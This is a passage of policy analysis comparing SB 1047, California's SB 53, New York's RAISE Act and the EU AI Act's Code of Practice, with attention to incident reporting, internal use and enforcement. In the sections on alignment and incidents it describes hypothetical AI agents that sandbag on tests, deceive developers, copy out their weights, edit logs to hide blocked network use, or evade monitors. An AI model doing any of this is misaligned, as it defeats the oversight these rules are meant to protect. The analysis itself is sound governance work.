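Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He wrote that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Finally, he wanted any solution to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

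Newsom's point about small models had a basis in the bill's text. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but the $100 million floor would still have excluded models that cost less to train. By itself, though, this is an argument for a broader bill, which would have increased the burden on the companies asking him for a veto.

The argument about high-risk settings is weaker. It suits harms such as a biased hiring tool, where the danger comes from a particular use. But a general-purpose model could help someone make a nerve agent in an ordinary chat window, a case that the European Commission's 2021 proposal had also missed. Newsom also wrote that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but its main duties concerned the model's capacity for critical harm. A developer did not have to assess each harmless function.

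His demand for evidence is harder to judge because he did not say how much would be enough. He said the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. He cited work at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, as an example of the evidence-based approach he preferred. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider that institute's guidance.

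Newsom's message did not mention the shutdown requirement, open-weight models or liability for misuse, although much of the debate had been about them. The veto therefore gives little indication of whether he would have accepted a narrower bill with a shutdown duty. The sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each house. The Senate had passed the bill by more than that, but the Assembly's 48 votes were six short, and legislators did not override the veto by the November deadline.

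### The expert report of June 2025

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

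The experts argued that policymakers should use evidence from modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as from harms that have already occurred. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers, that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models, and that adverse events be reported to the government. They found training compute the most attractive cost-based threshold for deciding what a law should cover, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. This partly supported Newsom's criticism.

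They did not endorse or oppose any particular bill, and their main recommendations included neither a shutdown requirement nor a ban on release. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, but members of Congress proposed a federal one in July 2026.

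## The European Union's rules for the most capable models, 2024 to 2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks before California's legislature passed SB 1047. During negotiations, legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal lacked. Developers have had to comply with this chapter since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers get extra time for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

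### What counts as systemic risk

The chapter's strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the definition in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from one model into hundreds of products that other companies build on it.

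The definition has no casualty figure or sum of money, unlike SB 1047, which set a threshold of $500 million in damage. Mass manipulation of voters could therefore qualify even if nobody died. But a harm that much weaker models could cause just as easily would not qualify, however severe, because it would not be specific to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) repeats examples from the Act's preamble, including easier development of chemical or biological weapons, unintended problems in controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

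Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. At the compute price Heim and Koessler use, that many operations would cost about $7 million.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A company planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold, so the notice can fall due months before the model is finished. With the notice, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. Technology's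 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says the arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. A company might succeed if it had used 2 × 10^25 operations inefficiently and its model scored far below the leading models on standard tests.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. This partly answers Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that small models can be dangerous too, although officials have to notice such a model first. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

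The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code thought the threshold would soon cover too many models. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they said they had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, and create a quick way to contest the presumption. Under the Act, the Commission can change the figure without new legislation, but it was still 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026.

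### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. The law firms behind Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* and activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduce the wording. A developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
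- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, marketing or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from these obligations. The article does not specify how many tests are enough or when a risk is too high, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the last is aimed at models with systemic risk.

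The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, while Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. His complaint has some basis, since the Code calls for risk tiers and outside evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention. Meta is still bound by Article 55, which requires a company that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

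The chapter's opening states that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). An official European standard would carry more weight, because a company that met one would be legally presumed to comply. A signatory to the Code can expect the AI Office to judge it against a known text, but the office may still find a breach.

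### The four named risks

Under the safety and security chapter, a company first writes a frontier AI framework, and it must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework must include the company's estimate of when it will build a model that passes the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The estimate could give regulators some warning, though the company may express it as a range or a probability.

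For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control, or "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

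The drafters argued with civil society groups over this list for months. The first draft, in November 2024, named six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. The second draft separated systemic risks from "additional risks for consideration", such as threats to fundamental rights. Critics objected that this ranked the risks when the Act does not, since the Act's definition of systemic risk lists fundamental rights alongside safety. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept the two categories.

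The best defence of the short list is the requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Weak models also discriminate, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems already cover uses such as recruitment. But one biased model in thousands of employers' software could do the kind of harm that spreads across a value chain. As a compromise, the final text requires a company to follow a structured process to look for risks beyond the four it names. The examples to consider include risks to non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes. The company makes the first judgement on whether any of these other risks is systemic.

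The final Code no longer lists automated AI research separately, but it treats the ability to do such research as a possible source of risk. Its entry on loss of control also mentions models that create or improve other models on their own.

### Testing and the decision to proceed

After identifying a risk, the company writes scenarios for how it might come about, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

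The testing rules are stricter. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the misusers in the scenario could, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming when it detects a test. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Testers given only three days with a model trained to refuse questions about viruses would learn little about what a determined attacker could extract from it.

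Outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

The company compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance. Each tier describes a measurable level of capability, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might set one tier at helping a trained biologist work faster and a higher one at guiding a novice through the whole process. The framework lists the safeguards the company would need at each tier. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can break safeguards.

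A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as withholding, restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. As written, this goes further than SB 1047, which would have let a company continue training a model it judged too dangerous to release.

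The Code's weakness is that each company defines "acceptable" risk for itself. The company has to justify its criteria, and the AI Office can challenge them, but the Code sets no common maximum for, for example, the chance of a thousand deaths. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions while each followed its own framework.

The Code gives examples of safeguards rather than a fixed list. A company might filter the training data, monitor inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse some requests, or release it first to vetted users. The Code does not separately require a shutdown capability, although Article 14 of the Act requires a stop procedure for high-risk systems. A company that could not shut down its model would find it hard to argue that the risk of losing control was acceptable, so the Code may require this capability in practice. The Code does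 not specify how fast a shutdown must be or which copies of the model it must reach.

The Code is more detailed on security. A company must protect a model's weights at least against insiders and against a criminal group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This minimum does not name foreign intelligence services, but the company must also plan for any other attackers it expects. The Code counts AI models as possible insider threats and requires measures, such as isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights. The security duties do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

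### Reports and incident deadlines

Before release, the company writes a Model Report for the AI Office. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that argument would fail, describes the safeguards, and includes every relevant test result. The company must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test so that officials can see what the model did. It must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

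The AI Office does not approve the report, so the reporting requirement is not a licensing system. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version by release day and the rest up to 15 business days later. Companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

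| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying them out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

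Loss of control has no reporting deadline of its own. If an agent evaded its monitors for a week inside a company's network but harmed nobody and left the weights where they were, none of these deadlines would clearly apply. The Code would treat the episode as a near miss, which can oblige the company to review its framework and update its Model Report if the episode undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office might then learn of it, but later, and only if the company decided that the episode had undermined that case.

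### How near this comes to an alignment requirement

The Code addresses alignment through a model's "propensities", its tendencies to behave in certain ways, as distinct from its abilities. For example, a model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. The propensities that may create systemic risk include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, lawlessness, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems. The Code's list of capabilities includes deception, defined as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This definition covers a model that recognises a test and underperforms to avoid oversight.

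A signatory's evaluations must cover the model's propensities as well as its capabilities where they bear on a systemic risk, and its Model Report must describe them. The report must also specify which principles the company intends the model to follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions and which requests it should refuse. "Human intent" alone would be too vague to test, since it leaves open whose intentions count, but the AI Office can compare a model's behaviour with the company's specification.

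The Code requires companies to investigate misalignment and keep the resulting systemic risk acceptable, but it does not require them to remove the misalignment. Risk tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. If tests showed that a model often lied about whether it had finished a task, the company could still release it, provided the company judged the model too weak to do great harm or trusted its monitoring to catch the lies.

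The rules reasonably stop short of requiring companies to certify that a model is aligned, since nobody has a reliable test for this. Such a requirement would either ban every model or reward companies for using weak tests. But the approach depends heavily on evaluations, and a capable model that hid its tendencies from the testers would receive a favourable report. This makes the rules on underperformance very important, though even a company that follows them carefully cannot be sure it has caught such a model.

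### The powers in force since August 2026

In the rules' first year, the AI Office could advise companies but not punish them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, which includes the office, has been able to use four kinds of power.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, and each request must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

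Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Commission can request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a risk where an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. These powers are the closest the Act comes to a suspension order for general-purpose models. Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the developer, and it can make commitments offered in that dialogue legally binding.

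Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. A start-up with no sales could still be fined up to €15 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

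An order that takes a model off the European market could cost a large company more than the fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. A recall would not remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

The AI Office has also opened an anonymous whistleblower tool for insiders, which the Code's chairs had asked for in 2025. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the Office that the developer has broken the rules. Members of the public have no formal way to complain, because the general complaints tool does not cover these rules.

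Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people days before its enforcement powers began. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit. Thirty-six people could examine a few models closely, but probably not every leading model after every update.

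### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, the office sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

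The Commission has not named the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, has reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab48 linked that number to the safety questions, but Mondaq's more detailed account links it to the questions on training data and copyright. If Mondaq is right, the number of companies answering questions about catastrophic risk is unknown and may be much smaller.

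A request does not mean that the Commission suspects a breach. As of early December 2026, these requests appear to be the only formal use of the powers over general-purpose models, and no fine, restriction or recall has been made public. Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against a large company, so the lack of penalties is little indication of how strict the office will be.

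### Models that a company uses before release

The sharpest legal dispute concerns models that a developer runs internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On a narrow reading of this definition, a company could train a model with far more than 10^25 operations, use it to write software and run experiments for a year, and have no duties under Article 55 until the company offered the model to customers.

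Strong arguments support a wider reading. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from development as well as from marketing and use, and the duty to notify can begin during training. Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The preamble supports both readings. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A preamble helps judges interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

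The Code's scope is wider, but it has gaps. Signatories promise to manage risk along "the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's definition of use includes use by the company itself. During development, signatories must run lighter tests at points they choose and protect unreleased weights from theft. But the full assessment is required only "at least before placing the model on the market", and the Model Report is due at the same stage, so neither deadline would arrive for a model that was never released.

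Enforcement is also difficult when a model is unreleased. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But a developer could argue that an unreleased research model is not a general-purpose model under the Act, so the Commission cannot evaluate it. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are remedies for products on the market, and they fit poorly when nobody outside the company has access to the model.

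Developers have a reasonable case for some freedom at this stage. They must run a model to find out whether it is dangerous, and fully assessing every experimental version would take testers' time away from the likely release candidates. This argument is strong for a version that engineers test for a week and discard, but much weaker for one that runs agents for thousands of employees every day, because such a model could steal its own weights or sabotage other systems even if it is never released. A duty that began with sustained internal use would distinguish these cases better than one that began at release.

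### The research and military exclusions

The Act separately exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Legislators wanted to protect universities and laboratories, most of whose models are harmless, but they set no upper limit on capability. A company that built a very powerful model only to automate its own AI research might claim the exemption, although it would have to show that science was the sole purpose and that the model did not also serve its commercial products.

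Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes also fall outside the Act, whoever operates them. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the preamble describes international law as the better framework for military AI. Critics can fairly reply that losing control of an autonomous system that controls weapons would be among the most damaging cases. The exclusion applies only to systems, not to general-purpose models. If a developer sells one model to both banks and a defence ministry, it keeps its duties for the model, but the Act does not cover the targeting system that the ministry builds with it. The Code also lets a company withhold parts of its Model Report from the AI Office if the national security laws of its home country require it.

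## State laws on published safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, 2025 and 2026

Three US states adopted laws on frontier models during the year in which developers had to follow the EU's rules but the Commission could not yet enforce them. California's SB 53 is in force, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three rely mainly on disclosure, and most of the wording in the New York and Illinois laws comes from California's.

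Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. In his signing statement he called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

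### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

The text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers risks that are foreseeable and material. A risk is catastrophic if a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or storage of one, would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses. A single incident must cause the harm, and it must involve the model doing one of three things:

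- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is clearer than the one in SB 1047, which left "mass casualties" undefined. It is also higher in dollar terms, since SB 1047 counted some harms from $500 million. "Property" includes intangible property, so a theft of $1.2 billion in digital currency would count. The act excludes lost equity value, such as a fall in a company's share price.

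The entry on evading control is the broadest of the three because it requires neither a crime nor intent to harm. It would cover a case in which an agent copied itself to outside servers and the copies overloaded an electricity grid, causing $2 billion in damage, even if no criminal law applied.

SB 53's entry on unsupervised conduct may not cover deaths that an AI agent causes through carelessness. If a company let an agent run a chemical plant by itself and the agent carelessly vented a toxic gas that killed 60 people, a prosecutor would struggle to call this murder or assault. The agent would not have evaded anyone's control either, so the deaths would probably fall outside the definition. SB 1047 might have covered them, since it included conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence. SB 53 also leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs with a model's help, which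 SB 1047 covered if the target was critical infrastructure. SB 53's definition also omits mass manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code must always consider.

The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a frontier model combined with other programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If the armed forces lawfully used a model in an operation that killed 200 people, for example, the deaths would not count.

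### Which developers it covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler had advised lawmakers to leave out. Unlike SB 1047, the act sets no minimum training cost, so cheaper chips will not exempt a model.

The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, such a model. The developer must itself have used that much compute, or intend to use it, so a start-up that lightly retrains someone else's open-weight model doesn't qualify. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory owned by a giant retailer would count as large.

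Most of SB 53's duties fall on large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each model they release and report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. But the section on penalties covers only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue that hid a fatal incident would break the law without facing a fine under it.

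### The framework and the transparency report

A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. They also include the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

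The act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" outside assessment, so a company that rarely uses outside assessors can comply by saying so. Companies also set their own thresholds. One company could set its threshold for biological weapons at a model that can help a trained scientist, and another at a model that can guide a complete beginner, and the state has no standard by which to reject either.

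A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework breaks the law, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable. This gives lawyers a reason to word them cautiously, because it is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate testing" than one of "at least four weeks of outside testing".

A company may also change its framework without anyone's consent. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change, so the public may not learn that a company has weakened a safeguard until after the model has been released.

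Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

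Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

### Risk from a company's own use of a model

The transparency report is due only when a developer "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A model used only inside the company therefore doesn't need one. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU's Code of Practice has no close equivalent to this requirement.

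A summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates in writing. The office must keep the summaries confidential and restrict them to staff who need to know. If a company used an unreleased model to run thousands of coding agents for a year, the office could learn of the risks well before the model's release.

How much the summaries reveal depends on the company, because it must summarize "any assessment" but the law doesn't prescribe how often it must assess or what tests it must run. The framework has to explain how the company assesses and manages these risks, so a company that made no assessments would probably breach its own framework, but one that made shallow assessments would not.

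### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 obliges frontier developers to report four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

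The first three require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a developer's most capable model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. Under the EU's Code, a signatory would have five days to report it. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Only the deception entry covers near misses, and its conditions are strict. If engineers found an agent editing its activity logs to hide its use of a blocked network, the agent would have deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring, but the company would still have to decide whether the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses. If the agent had escaped through an open port without hiding anything, the company would have had no deception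 to report, though the escape might have been just as alarming. The act also does not define "loss of control".

This entry and the item on models that circumvent oversight are the closest the act has to a rule on alignment. A company must notice and report some kinds of misaligned behaviour, but it has no duty to prevent them beyond the commitments in its framework.

Developers must ordinarily report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review the developers' reports and may pass them on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The act does not give the office power to order a company to fix, restrict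 or stop a model.

SB 53 also lets the office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. A company that opts into the federal rule and then breaks it also breaks the California law.

### Whistleblowers

SB 53 gives special protection to staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the act, or about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because much dangerous conduct would be lawful under the act. An engineer who thinks a release is reckless can report it even if the company has fully followed its framework.

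In court, a covered employee needs to show only that the report probably contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order the employer to pay the employee's legal fees and can grant temporary relief while the case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses.

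The protected group does not include a salesperson who overhears a worrying conversation or, going by the law's wording, an independent contractor who tests models. Employees outside the group keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, but that law protects reports of legal violations, so it helps less when a dangerous practice is legal.

### Penalties, and what the act does not require

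Only the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, that maximum is about 0.003 per cent of revenue, while the EU's ceiling would be about $900 million. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would hurt a company that sells to banks and governments, but the fine alone would not change a decision about a major product.

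SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to shut a model down. It also sets no level of safety that a model must reach before training, internal use or release. A company that found and disclosed a serious catastrophic risk from a model could still release it, unless the company had promised otherwise in its framework.

SB 53 drops SB 1047's shutdown requirement, duty of reasonable care, ban on unreasonably risky releases and yearly outside audit. It keeps the published safety document, incident reports and whistleblower rules. The act's opening statement of intent says that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections impose no such duty. The act could compel a shutdown only if a company's own framework lists shutdown among its responses to an incident, because the company must follow its framework.

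The case for such a light law is that disclosure gives legislators the evidence they lacked in 2024, with little burden on anyone. The findings in SB 53 support this reading, stating that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, though not all do so consistently, and that smaller companies may need "additional legislation" later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates stricter regulation, made the opposing case in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It wanted companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, so that the public had recourse against companies that failed to do so. It also wanted agencies to be able to write formal standards and enforce them.

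The group also said that SB 53 has no good way to keep up with the technology. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. SB 1047 would have had an agency reset the compute threshold annually. If the estimates of falling compute requirements are roughly right, a threshold that can only be changed by statute will be out of date for most of the time it is in force.

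### New York's RAISE Act, before and after

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation presented it as the better model, but by March 2026 the state had removed the provision the group admired.

The June text, reproduced on AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53. It applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and had spent more than $100 million in total training such models. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million. This would have included some capable models that fall below a pure compute threshold.

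Its central rule barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

"Deploy" in this version included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The prohibition would therefore have stopped a company from using a model to write its own software if the model was too dangerous to sell. Developers would also have had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The attorney general could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and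 $30 million for a later one. The bill did not require a shutdown capability, though a judge might have used an injunction to take a model off the market.

According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association objected that developers cannot foresee every harm their products might cause, that the bill would curb open-source development, and that companies would withhold advanced models from New York. The objection about foresight is weaker than it sounds, because the June text held a developer responsible for another person's crime only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the crime was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. The objection about open-source development is stronger, because a developer that can't take back its weights would have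 had to judge the risk of every later modification at release.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original text was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records it as entering into force on 19 March. If so, New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was in force for eight days before the amendment postponed the whole law until 1 January 2027.

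The New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* amends the RAISE Act by replacing the original article with one that closely follows SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the amended act also adopts California's test for which models are covered. The amendment removes the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty to implement appropriate safeguards, the requirement for repeatable test records, the rule on distilled models and the injunctions. It also lowers the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

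Some changes broadened the law. The amendment lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and added the entry on models that evade control. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it also removed the language on substantial factors and probable consequences, so a model need only "materially contribute" to the harm. A broader definition has less effect, however, when it determines what a company must write about instead of what it may release.

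New York kept or added several requirements that California lacks. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which leaves less room for generalities. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that it happened or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. However, the amendment replaced the June text's broad list of incidents with California's list of four. A company needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

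New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and the large developers will pay for it. The office may write rules and consider requiring more reporting, including information after an incident. Of the three states' bodies, only this office has a general power to add detail to the law. That power covers information, so the office probably could not use it to restore the limit on releases.

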